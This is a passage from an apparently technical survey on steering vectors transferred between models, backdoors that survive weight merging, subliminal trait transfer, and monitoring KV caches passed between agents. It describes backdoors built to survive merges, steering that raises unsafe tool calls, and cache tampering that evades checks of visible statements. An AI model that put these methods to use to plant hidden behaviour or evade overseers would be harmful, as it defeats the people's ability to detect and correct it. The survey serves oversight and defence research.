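If every fraction were 0 or 1, this vector would point in the same direction as the difference of means. The maps came only from harmless tool-use requests. The final test had 40 scenarios in five languages, with four responses to each. The models proposed tool calls but did not run them.

The table shows the change in the rate of unsafe calls, in percentage points. For the first two columns, but not the last, the system prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

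| Sender and receiver | Mapped direction, added | Receiver's own direction, added | Mapped direction, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | not tested |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

The same vector can therefore make a model more or less safe, depending on its sign. Accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points across all interventions, so a capability test could easily miss the change in safety. Bonás and colleagues chose the strength of each direction separately, so the first two columns do not compare directions at equal strength. For the Llama receiver, they used twice the strength for its own direction as for the mapped one.

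Random directions of the same size changed the receivers' rates by at most 1.6 points, which rules out simple disturbance as the cause of the larger effects. However, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a direction built from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, far more than the real direction did. Although shuffling breaks the link between activations and unsafe responses, the direction still combines activations from harmful requests with tools attached, so it may encourage tool calls in general. For this model, at least, the result does not show that the small model's representation of an unsafe call transferred.

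Language models labelled all the responses, with no human check, and the estimated reduction for the large Llama ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points depending on which model was the judge. The layers for the Qwen models were chosen using only two unsafe responses for the sender and four for the receiver. Fitting the map and choosing the strength both require access to the receiver, so these results do not show that someone could prepare a working direction without that access.

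### Moving the activation of one input

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) tests whether activations can carry facts. The sender processes its prompt up to a chosen layer. Software then adds the sender's last-token activation to the receiver's, averages the two, or replaces the receiver's with the sender's. The receiver continues processing from there.

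In one game, the sender's prompt placed a person at a landmark, such as the Acropolis, and the receiver had to name the country. In another, the sender had notes about companies and the receiver had to choose an investment. Both agents were copies of the same model, so they didn't need a map between their activation spaces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the receiver gets | Country, 3B | Investment, 3B | Country, 8B | Investment, 8B |
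|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.0 | 38.6 | 2.0 | 54.3 |
| A text message | 69.0 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 85.7 |
| The sender's activation, added | 34.0 | 50.0 | 71.0 | 85.7 |
| The sender's activation, replacing its own | 78.0 | 90.0 | 83.0 | 95.7 |
| Both prompts as text | 84.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |

Without a message, the receiver almost never named the right country, so the activation must have supplied the information. Replacement worked better than addition, which fits Deng and colleagues' results. Replacement's lead over text is less certain. The paper reports confidence intervals less than one point wide, but with 100 prompts, a score of 78% has a sampling error of about 8 points either way. The researchers also chose layer 26 in both models partly based on results from these same games.

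Evidence from transfers between different models is harder to interpret. Ramesh and Li replaced an activation in Llama-3.1-8B with one from Llama-3.2-3B while both processed the same benchmark question. This scored higher than a text debate between the models on five of seven benchmarks and used less than a quarter of the compute. On grade-school maths it scored 64%, compared with 75% for the debate. But the models' scores when tested alone suggest a formatting problem. The 3B model scored 0% on professional law and 11% on college biology, where guessing among four options would give 25%. As with the medical questions in Cheng and colleagues' audit, the message may have helped the receiver state an answer without giving it any information about the question. A mismatched-message control would help test this.

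The map that Ramesh and Li fitted, a matrix trained on 3,072 web sentences, raised the score on four benchmarks and lowered it on three. The gains without any map are surprising because Gupta and colleagues found little relation between the coordinates of separately developed models.

### A close match that the receiver could not use

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested a fitted map between different models with more controls. The map was linear and ran from Pythia-160M, the sender, to Pythia-410M, the receiver. These small models share a tokenizer, and both processed the same 396 questions that each required several reasoning steps. The map fitted well. Its output had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the receiver's real activations and captured 88% of their variation after scaling to equal length.

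| What the receiver gets | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The question and its context | 8.8 |
| The question and a text message from the sender | 8.3 |
| Translated activations, added weakly | 9.3 |
| Translated activations, replacing its own | 0.3 |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8 |
| Translated activations from another question | 0.5 |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8 |

Adding the translated activations produced no gain beyond what chance could explain, and replacing the receiver's activations with them destroyed its ability to answer. Reinserting the receiver's own activations changed nothing, so the software was not at fault. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped. After that correction, activations from the right question did hardly better than those from another question, so there is no sign that their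 content reached the receiver.

A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, and the part of the vector pointing in wrong directions is 23% as long as the whole. If a model distinguishes inputs by small differences, an error of that size could hide them. Replacing an activation is also a more demanding test than steering, because the replacement has to supply everything that later layers need. A mapped steering direction is added to the receiver's own activation and only has to push the receiver the right way on average.

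Replacement clearly failed, but the evidence that addition doesn't help is weaker. The receiver got fewer than 9% of the questions right to begin with, and a text message did not help it either. It also had the whole question and its context, so the sender had no facts to add. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models, one layer in each, and an untrained receiver.

Their result is compatible with Ramesh and Li's games, where the agents were identical, the software replaced only one token's activation, and the sender had information the receiver lacked. The main experiments in these two papers don't test whether a fitted map can pass a fact known only to the sender to a different model. Until someone tests that, the evidence that activations can carry content is much stronger for copies of one model than for different models. There is stronger evidence that directions can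 be moved between models of different sizes and families.

### What a successful steer proves

A mapped direction may change the receiver's behaviour without putting the receiver in the state it would normally be in when behaving that way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested within single models whether steering produces that normal state, and found that it did in one case but not in two others.

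Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed one bit of that state inside the model and left the written text alone. If the model used the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new state, and it did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state and not just a particular answer.

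The other two cases used function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. One made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and the other made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Each prompt had ten examples with shuffled answers, so the model could not easily work out the task. If the vector recreated the normal state for the task, then inserting the activation from a correct prompt at the same layer should also work, and so should adding the vector scaled to the natural difference in activations between the correct and shuffled prompts.

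Neither did. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of copying the correct prompt's last-token activation at the edited layer and every later layer. Because this includes the final layer, 100% is the shift that the correct prompt would produce.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
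| Steering vector, full size | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Comparison directions, full size | 17.5 to 66.5 | −31.6 to 8.5 |

The full-size vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They produced the right answers by shifting the model's activations much further than a normal prompt does at that point. Only the intended direction worked in Llama, but three other structured directions worked at least as well in Qwen, so successful steering in Qwen was weak evidence about what the vector represented.

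Shih and colleagues tested one strong setting per model and edited only the last token. The normal task state may be spread over many tokens or layers, and copying one activation would then miss it. Their results still show that a successful steer proves only that the receiver's behaviour can change in response to the vector. A researcher needs comparison directions of the same size, like the shuffled labels in PRISM, to show that the vector carries a particular concept. Showing that the model uses the vector as a state also requires checking that later steps change in the way that state implies.

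### Whether text could cover the same ground

Mishra and colleagues proved that a steering vector made by the difference-of-means recipe almost surely has no exactly equivalent prompt. An overseer therefore cannot count on translating such vectors into equivalent text and reading that instead. They also showed that if a vector is chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token, the steered run and that prompt's run almost surely differ at the next token.

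A prompt may still be able to produce the same behaviour. In November 2026, Akar published an automated search for short texts that affect a model's activations similarly to a steering vector. Adding a German steering vector to Gemma-2-2B at the tokens just before the answer made it reply in German to 90% of 30 English prompts. Texts found separately for each prompt did so 87% of the time, and 97% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B. A single text trained on 20 prompts worked on 73% of new prompts for Gemma, 80% for Qwen and 97% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The match was clearly weaker for a second behaviour.

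These results do not contradict the proof, because different internal states can lead to the same kind of answer. They also do not give overseers a reliable translation. The shared texts were mostly unreadable, and the match was shown only for the behaviour that Akar measured, so a text could reproduce the German output but not a side effect of the steering. German is an easy case, since anyone can ask for it in a sentence. More importantly, whoever steers a model does not need to put the equivalent text in the prompt, so an overseer who reads the conversation would not find it.

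Looking up the tokens closest to a steering vector is quicker than searching for a text, and it sometimes gives sensible results. When Lee and colleagues did this for a vector that favours short-term rewards, they found words such as "simpler" and "immediate". However, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which tested 12 tasks on six models, found that steering can succeed even when such a lookup cannot recover the right answer from any layer. A lookup that returns nothing meaningful is therefore not evidence that a vector is harmless.

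### What to record

The text may show no sign of the intervention, so an overseer needs a record detailed enough to repeat it. The record should include the vector, a hash of the weights of the model that produced it, and the layer and token position where the software read it. For a steering direction, it should also include the two sets of example texts used to compute the direction. For an activation that carries content, it should also include the sender's full input, so that someone with the sender's weights can recompute the activation and compare it with the recorded one.

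A record of a transfer needs a separate entry for the receiving layer, because corresponding layers are not always at the same depth. PRISM moved directions from layer 26 of 32 to layer 78 of 80 in Llama, but from layer 21 of 34 to layer 20 of 40 in Ministral. Sudakov and colleagues trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of models and found that each receiver layer corresponds best to a band of sender layers. In their method, the weights on those layers also change with the input, so a fixed pair of layer numbers would not describe the transfer.

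An intervention's position includes how long it lasts. Ramesh and Li edited one token's activation once, while PRISM added its direction throughout the prompt and the answer. An edit made during prefill stays in the KV cache, so the operator should mark any cache computed with it and not reuse that cache for requests that should not be steered.

A steering strength can't be interpreted without its sign and units. Sadeghi and Becker set strength as a fraction of the activation's length, but still had to use values ten times smaller for Gemma than for the other two models. If a log records only "0.1", the push could be mild in one model and severe in another.

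An overseer needs a hash of the map, the texts used to fit it, and a record of whether the software kept the offset and how it rescaled the result. Refitting the map can change the vector that reaches the receiver even if the sender's vector stays the same. With these records and the sender's vector, the overseer can rebuild the exact vector that reached the receiver, test it there, and compare its effect with that of random and shuffled-label vectors of the same size.

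## Behaviour that survives when weights are merged

An operator can stop adding a steering vector at any time, but has nothing comparable to switch off once weights are merged. Developers merge models to combine their skills without further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. The practice is common. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* that more than 160 merged models descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

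Most merges follow one formula:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the base model's weights, $\theta_i$ denotes contributor $i$'s weights, and $\tau_i$ denotes that contributor's task vector. The number $\lambda_i$ sets how much of $\tau_i$ goes into the merge.

A behaviour that only one contributor has may or may not survive merging. It could be a skill the developer wants or a backdoor, a trained behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input.

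### Why the models need a common base

Adding weights position by position makes sense only if each position does the same job in every model. For example, take two small networks, each with one input $x$ and two hidden units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Network A multiplies $x$ by 1 and −1 on the way into the units, then multiplies the units' outputs by 1 and −1 and adds them, so its output always equals $x$. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its weights are −1 and 1 on the way in and −1 and 1 on the way out. Its output also equals $x$. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

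The $n$ hidden units in a layer can be ordered in $n!$ ways. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that a network with $L$ layers of this size therefore has $(n!)^L$ equivalent versions. Nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same one. Fine-tunes of one base model avoid this problem because their hidden units mostly keep the roles they acquired in pretraining.

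It also helps that fine-tunes stay close together. For the average of two models, Song and Zheng give the bound

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\beta$ limits how sharply it curves. Halving the distance between the models cuts the possible damage to a quarter. The bound concerns average loss, though, so it offers no assurance about a behaviour that appears on one input in a million.

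### What each method does to one contributor's behaviour

Simple averaging sets every $\lambda_i$ to $1/n$. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced task arithmetic, in which the developer chooses the scale, often larger than $1/n$. The developer can also subtract a task vector to remove a behaviour, such as writing toxic text.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found that contributors' changes often interfere with each other. Some models make small, unimportant changes to a weight that matters a lot to another model, and some push the same weight in opposite directions. Their method, TIES, handles this in three steps:

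1. **Trim:** keep the largest 20% of the values in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign:** for each weight, add up the remaining values and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. **Merge:** average only the values with that sign, ignoring the zeros.

The software then scales the result, by 1 in the default recipe, and adds it to the base.

Suppose a behaviour depends on a single weight and appears only if that weight rises by at least 0.5. One of four contributors raises it by 0.8. The table gives the change in the weight after merging, assuming that all non-zero values survive trimming. For task arithmetic, the scale is 0.4, which Yadav and colleagues cite as the recommended value when there is no data for tuning.

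| Changes in the four models | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.8, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.025 | −0.04 | −0.30 |

Averaging and task arithmetic make the change too small to produce the behaviour. TIES keeps the full change in the first two rows and discards it in the third, where the other three models together outweigh it. Real behaviours depend on many weights, so TIES may keep part of a behaviour and drop the rest.

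Merging dilutes a behaviour only if the other models lack it. If all four models raise the weight by 0.8, averaging also raises it by 0.8, and task arithmetic at a scale of 0.4 raises it by 1.28.

The effects of separate fine-tunes can also add up when the models are merged. Suppose two fine-tunes each weaken a model's refusals a little by shifting some internal quantity by 0.4, and harmful answers appear once the shift reaches 0.5. Each model passes a safety test alone. Task arithmetic with both scales at 1 produces a shift of 0.8, so the merged model fails the test, whereas averaging the two models keeps the shift at 0.4 and the merged model passes.

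Averaging weights is not always safe, because the merged model can have a behaviour that neither original had. A network multiplies the outputs of one layer by the weights of the next, so the strength of a behaviour can depend on the product of two weights. Suppose both weights start at 0. If one contributor raises only the first to 1 and another raises only the second to 1, the strength is 0 in each contributor's model. In the averaged model, both weights are 0.5 and the strength is 0.25.

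Merging weakens wanted skills in the same way as unwanted behaviours. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, copies of the language model T5-large, each fine-tuned and tested on a different task, scored 88.8 on average. Merging them into one model lowered the average to 59.6 with simple averaging, 73.5 with task arithmetic and 74.4 with TIES. A developer who chooses a merging method because it preserves more skill may also preserve more of whatever else the original models learned.

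### Merging as a defence

In 2024, dilution looked like an easy way to remove backdoors. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) gave each of five copies of BERT, a small language model, a different backdoor. The models classified film reviews, and each backdoor's trigger made its model label positive reviews negative. The table shows the percentage of triggered reviews that were mislabelled this way, and the last column shows how often a clean model made the same mistake.

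| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with a clean model | All five averaged | All five and a clean model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Added sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words linked to a label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

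Averaging with four other backdoored models weakened the backdoors more than averaging with one clean model did. The formula predicts this, since each task vector then has a weight of one fifth instead of one half. Some triggers still have high rates, mostly because of ordinary error. For the trigger based on words linked to a label, the final merge was 6 points above the clean model. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 93% throughout.

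*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger effect in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained to mark other models' answers. Once backdoored, this judge gave the top mark to 93.8% of answers that contained the trigger. Tong and colleagues then averaged its weights with those of a second backdoored judge, which compared answers in pairs. The merged judge never gave a triggered answer the top mark, and the average mark fell from 4.9 to 1.6 out of 5, close to a clean judge's 1.5.

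Merging had a less clear effect on ordinary judging. On normal answers, the merged judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini's marks 53.8% of the time, up from 45.0%. The test had only 80 prompts, so the gain is about seven answers. In two tests with weaker backdoors, merging lowered agreement, in one case from 55.0% to 35.0%.

### Backdoors that survive merging

These defences worked against backdoors that were not designed to survive merging. *BadMerging* (2024) showed that an attacker who plans for merging can compromise the whole merged model through a single contributed model, even without knowing how the developer will merge them.

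Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, found the same in language models. They merged three fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B, one of them backdoored, using four methods. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0% with every method. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked 92 to 100% of the time, including on the two tasks that clean contributors had supplied. Merging had therefore spread the backdoor to tasks the attacker hadn't trained on.

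Accuracy on ordinary inputs did little to reveal the backdoor. With task arithmetic, the compromised merge scored 74.4%, 84.6% and 84.8% on the three tasks, compared with 77.8%, 84.6% and 85.8% for a fully clean merge. Some developers build a "greedy soup", which adds a model only if the merge then does better on held-out data. That rule would not exclude a backdoored model that is good at its normal task.

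Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They describe a backdoor as a task vector of its own, the difference between a backdoored fine-tune and a clean fine-tune for the same task:

$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

They then compared two kinds of trigger in image classifiers by averaging one backdoored model with nine clean ones. An ordinary trigger, a fixed pattern that has no particular effect on the base model, worked about 0.2% of the time after merging. The other kind exploits a weakness the base model already has, and it still worked 27% of the time on one dataset and 84% on another.

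This follows from the merge formula, where adding clean contributors to an average shrinks the weight on each task vector but the base weights $\theta_0$ are always included in full. Every clean contributor also shares any weakness in the base model, so averaging doesn't dilute it. Pawlak and colleagues confirmed that triggers of this kind still worked on merges of only clean models.

A later experiment supports this account. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, tested a merge in which the attacker supplied the model for one task and aimed the trigger at another task, whose model came from a clean contributor. The trigger worked on the clean model 79.3% of the time before merging, and on the merged model 98.4% of the time.

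Weaknesses in the base model can't explain every surviving backdoor. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed rare word as the trigger, without tailoring it to a weakness in the base model, so the contributor's change was probably strong enough to work even after merging diluted it. Pawlak and colleagues also made a fixed-pattern backdoor more resistant, and it then worked 12% and 29% of the time on the two datasets, even when merged with the nine clean models. Their experiments cover only image classifiers, so nobody has yet shown how often language models have exploitable weaknesses that a merge would preserve.

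Merging therefore helps most against backdoors introduced when nobody expected a merge, for example when a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned public data. It is a poor defence against a contributor who knows that others will merge the model.

### Repairing a merged model

If a backdoor is a vector, a developer might be able to subtract it. The developer usually doesn't know the trigger, so Pawlak and colleagues computed the vector for a simple trigger of their own, a white square, and subtracted that. Different backdoors have partly similar vectors, so this modestly weakened the unknown one. The unknown backdoor's success rate fell from 27% to 21% on one dataset and from 84% to 67% on the other. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

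Zhu and colleagues argue that editing weights directly is too crude, because the same weights serve the backdoor and the normal tasks. Their method works on features, the activations inside the network. It relies on an approximate rule for two fine-tunes of one base:

$$f\big(\alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j\big) \approx \alpha f(\theta_i) + (1-\alpha) f(\theta_j)$$

Mixing the weights of two models gives roughly the same features as mixing their features. The error is at most $\alpha(1-\alpha)\beta\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2/2$, where $\beta$ now bounds the curvature of the features. For an equal mix, this has the same form as Song and Zheng's bound, so the approximation also depends on the models having stayed close to their common base.

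The repair has four steps:

1. The software divides the merged model's features into a part that determines normal classification and a remainder.
2. It learns changes to the input that shift the remainder strongly and leave the first part alone. These changes stand in for the unknown trigger.
3. It trains an extra model to classify correctly despite such changes, including when its features are mixed in various proportions with those of the merged model.
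4. It merges the extra model into the compromised one.

The table gives results for a merge of six image classifiers. Accuracy is the average over the six tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Trigger works | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised merge | 98.42 | 63.62 |
| After subtracting a known backdoor | 64.18 | 42.85 |
| After the feature-space repair | 0.49 | 58.67 |

The repair almost eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Subtraction lowered accuracy by more than 20 points here, far more than in Pawlak and colleagues' own test. They had merged ten models trained for the same task, whereas Zhu and colleagues merged models for six different tasks, so subtraction may do more damage when the merged models have less in common.

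The trigger still changed 9.9% of predictions on the other five tasks, down from 69.6%. The repair reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew about the method from 99.96% to 2.38%. When the attacker had used a LoRA adapter, the repair left a success rate of 3.84%, slightly worse than the 3.18% left by an existing method that makes a model less sensitive to small weight changes. The repair also needs images to train on (10,000 in these tests), and it has not yet been shown to work on models that generate text.

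### Why safe contributors do not make a safe merge

Li, Zhang and colleagues reported in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (April 2026) that models with acceptable individual safety scores can merge into one that gives harmful answers to 71.9 to 85.4% of harmful requests. Before merging, two of the Llama models gave harmful answers 23 to 26% of the time, compared with 1 to 3% for the originals, so a comparison with the originals would have raised suspicion. One of the Mistral models showed no increase.

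When Li and colleagues merged the unaltered models, the rates stayed between 1.9% and 24.0%, close to those of the individual models, so merging alone did not cause the harm. Both models in each pair had been trained to behave safely, and averaging does not weaken what they share.

Chen and colleagues show that even one model that passes its own checks can make the merged model unsafe, and they recommend auditing models both before and after merging. A safety test can confirm that a model is within safe limits without measuring how close it is to them. If it is close, the weight changes from merging can push it past them.

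Developers therefore can't certify a merge by checking only the contributors. Ten contributors allow 1,013 merges of two or more models, each with many possible scales. Nobody can test them all in advance, so the developer has to test the merge that will run, and test it again after changing a scale or a contributor. Inspecting the model's caches can't replace these tests, because strongly trained behaviours can act through the weights during decode.

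When a merged model fails a test, the developer can look for the source by rebuilding the merge without each contributor in turn. This takes one extra merge per contributor, and merging is simple arithmetic. If the failure disappears when one model is left out, that model was necessary for the failure, though others may have contributed. Rebuilding requires a record of the base model, a hash of each contributor's weights, the merge method and the scales. Some methods, such as DARE, drop values from the task vectors at random, so the record also needs the random seed. The main limit is that the developer must already have an input that reveals the problem, which for a backdoor means knowing the trigger.

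### Traits that pass through training data

Shared starting weights also matter when one model learns from another's output. Cloud and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate data that did not mention the animal, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on the data acquired the same preference. They called this subliminal learning and did not find it when the teacher and student had independent starting weights.

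A simplified calculation shows why shared weights help. Suppose the student starts at $\theta_0$ and the teacher is at $\theta_0 + \tau$, where $\tau$ is small. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\tau$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of training on the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\Delta = \eta J^\top J \tau$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's task vector is

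$$\tau \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\tau \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly toward the teacher in weight space, whatever the training data are about. In effect, training begins to copy the teacher's task vector into the student. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because $\tau$ no longer describes the difference between them.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much sharing is necessary. They trained students on number sequences from teachers that favoured an animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model. The table gives the median percentage-point rise in the animal's probability, counting only the students that named the animal more readily than every control.

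| What teacher and student share | Pythia-160M | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 35.3 | 9.6 |
| Only the initial random weights | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Only the pretraining data | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The Pythia models all trained on the same texts, so for them sharing the data means seeing the texts in the same order. For the OLMo models, it means training on the same collection of texts.

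Some transfer occurred in every condition, so shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, but transfer was much stronger when both models came from the same pretrained model. Sharing only the initial random weights clearly increased transfer in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student, which named the three target animals less often after training than before.

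The advantage of common ancestry depends on how the student learns. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of on numbers the teacher had generated, students built on the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. In a wider test of this method, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

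In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of training with LoRA adapters, because it disappeared in their tests when they updated all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so adapters can't be the whole explanation. The effect may still be fragile, since Nief and colleagues also found that it depended heavily on whether the student's context, such as its system prompt, was the same in training and in use.

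Subliminal learning weakens the case for merging as a defence, because merging dilutes an unwanted trait only if the other models lack it. If several of them learned from data that one model generated, they may share its trait, and averaging would preserve it. Reading the data may not reveal the trait. In Pythia, randomly ordered number sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference. A developer who wants to merge independent models therefore has to find out which models generated their training data.

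## Monitoring caches and activations in transit

Unlike merged weights, caches and activations pass from one model to another in a form that an overseer can inspect on the way. The overseer would want to know whether the state arrived unchanged, what it contains, and what it will make the receiver do. These questions need different methods, because a cache can arrive intact and still contain private data or mislead the receiver.

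### Visible statements and hidden caches

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) built a system in which people can read only part of what the agents exchange. Several specialists each hold different evidence about a question. Each writes a short statement for the record and sends its full KV cache to a coordinator, which answers the question. The cache covers the specialist's prompt and five reasoning steps that produce no text. A checker scores the statements and can exclude a specialist, but it never sees the caches.

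In a test with Qwen3-4B on 65 HiddenBench questions, where each hidden fact goes to only one specialist, the coordinator's exact-match accuracy was 0.231 (15 correct) with the statements alone and 0.338 (22 correct) with the caches. This seven-question difference is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.015 to 0.231 and chance would produce a gap this large about 14% of the time. A larger test on 7,405 HotpotQA questions gives stronger evidence, with accuracy rising from 0.244 to 0.450.

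The comparison favours the caches because each one includes the specialist's whole prompt with all its evidence, while the statements were short. A longer text message might close some of the gap. Still, the coordinator did use the caches, since for 10 of 21 correct answers, leaving out one particular specialist made the answer wrong.

Brito and Baquero then made one specialist in each group unreliable. In one test, they told it to argue for a wrong answer. In others, they left its statement unchanged and altered only the cache entries from its five reasoning steps. The table gives the coordinator's accuracy. The two figures for the unaltered system come from separate runs.

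| Change to one specialist | No check | With a check of the statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| Told to argue for a wrong answer | 0.231 | 0.200 |
| Cache entries replaced with random numbers | 0.000 | 0.154 |
| Cache entries multiplied by eight | 0.000 | 0.138 |

Changing a few cache entries made every answer wrong, and checking the visible text recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The checker was poor even at finding the specialists that argued for a wrong answer, excluding 33 of those 65 (51%) but also 89 of the 188 honest ones (47%). Reversing the sign of every number in the same entries, however, left accuracy about where it was before the tampering, at 0.354. Statistical filters for unusual caches failed against tampering designed to evade them.

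### What an authentication code binds together

Brito and Baquero had more success with a message authentication code, a short tag that software computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone can recompute an ordinary checksum after changing a message, but only someone with the key can compute a matching tag. The sender's software computes

$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k\big(\text{specialist},\ \text{session},\ \text{model},\ H(\text{statement}),\ \text{format},\ H(\text{cache})\big)$$

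where $k$ is the key, $H$ is a hash function, and HMAC is a standard way to build such a tag. Brito and Baquero call the list in brackets a manifest. The receiver's software builds the manifest again from what arrived, recomputes the tag, and rejects the cache if the tags differ.

The tag binds all of these items together, so changing one number in the cache changes $H(\text{cache})$ and therefore the tag. Including the session prevents someone from reusing an old cache, and including the statement prevents them from pairing a cache with different visible text. The provenance in a prefix cache's lookup key helps prevent accidental mix-ups, but anyone can compute it without a secret, so it does not stop an intruder from substituting a cache.

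The manifest check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These counts are less informative than they look because the test used saved descriptions of the caches, as the software had not saved the full caches from the earlier experiments. In separate tests on real cache data, the check rejected caches with a single changed value, the wrong session or the wrong key. The method's security depends mainly on the hash function and on keeping the key secret.

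An authentication code, or tag, shows that a cache came from a particular specialist and wasn't changed in transit, but not whether its contents are misleading. A dishonest specialist has the key, so it can compute a valid tag for a misleading cache. An honest specialist that has followed an instruction planted in a document can do the same without meaning to. The receiver also holds the key and could have made the tag itself, so the tag can't prove to a later investigator who sent the cache. A digital signature could prove this, because only the sender holds the signing key.

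The operator also has to decide what to do when a tag doesn't match. On HiddenBench, ignoring the specialist gave an accuracy of 0.338, while using its visible statement instead of the cache gave 0.185. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the two policies scored 0.450 and 0.460 respectively, so the better choice seems to depend on the task.

### A watermark inside the cache

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the evidence of origin in the cache's own numbers. In each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 channels in every head and assigns a plus or minus sign to each position. The sender's software adds a small amount $\alpha$ with that sign. For one value $V$ with sign $\sigma$, the marked value and the result of the detector's first step are

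$$\tilde V = V + \alpha\sigma, \qquad \tilde V\sigma = V\sigma + \alpha$$

The second equation holds because $\sigma^2 = 1$. Over many positions, the terms $V\sigma$ mostly cancel and $\alpha$ remains. With the wrong key, the signs don't match and the added amounts cancel too. The detector scores how closely the result resembles a constant $\alpha$, then averages the scores over layers and over attention keys and values.

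The watermark was good at showing who had marked a cache. Beheshti and Xu tested it in a four-agent LatentMAS system running Qwen3-4B. The agents passed 1,500 caches to one another while solving GSM8K problems. Every cache scored at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. The system's accuracy on the problems was 92.4% with the watermark and 92.0% without it.

The watermark was much worse at showing whether anyone had changed the cache. Beheshti and Xu call it fragile, meaning that any change strong enough to affect the answers should also disrupt the mark. They accept a cache if its score is above 0.01. The table shows the results of altering marked caches.

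| Change to the cache | Watermark score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4 |
| Stored in 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0 |
| Weak noise added to values | 0.291 | 0.0 |
| Weak noise added to keys | 0.272 | 2.6 |
| Strong noise added to both | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| A harmful direction added to both | 0.302 | 1.4 |

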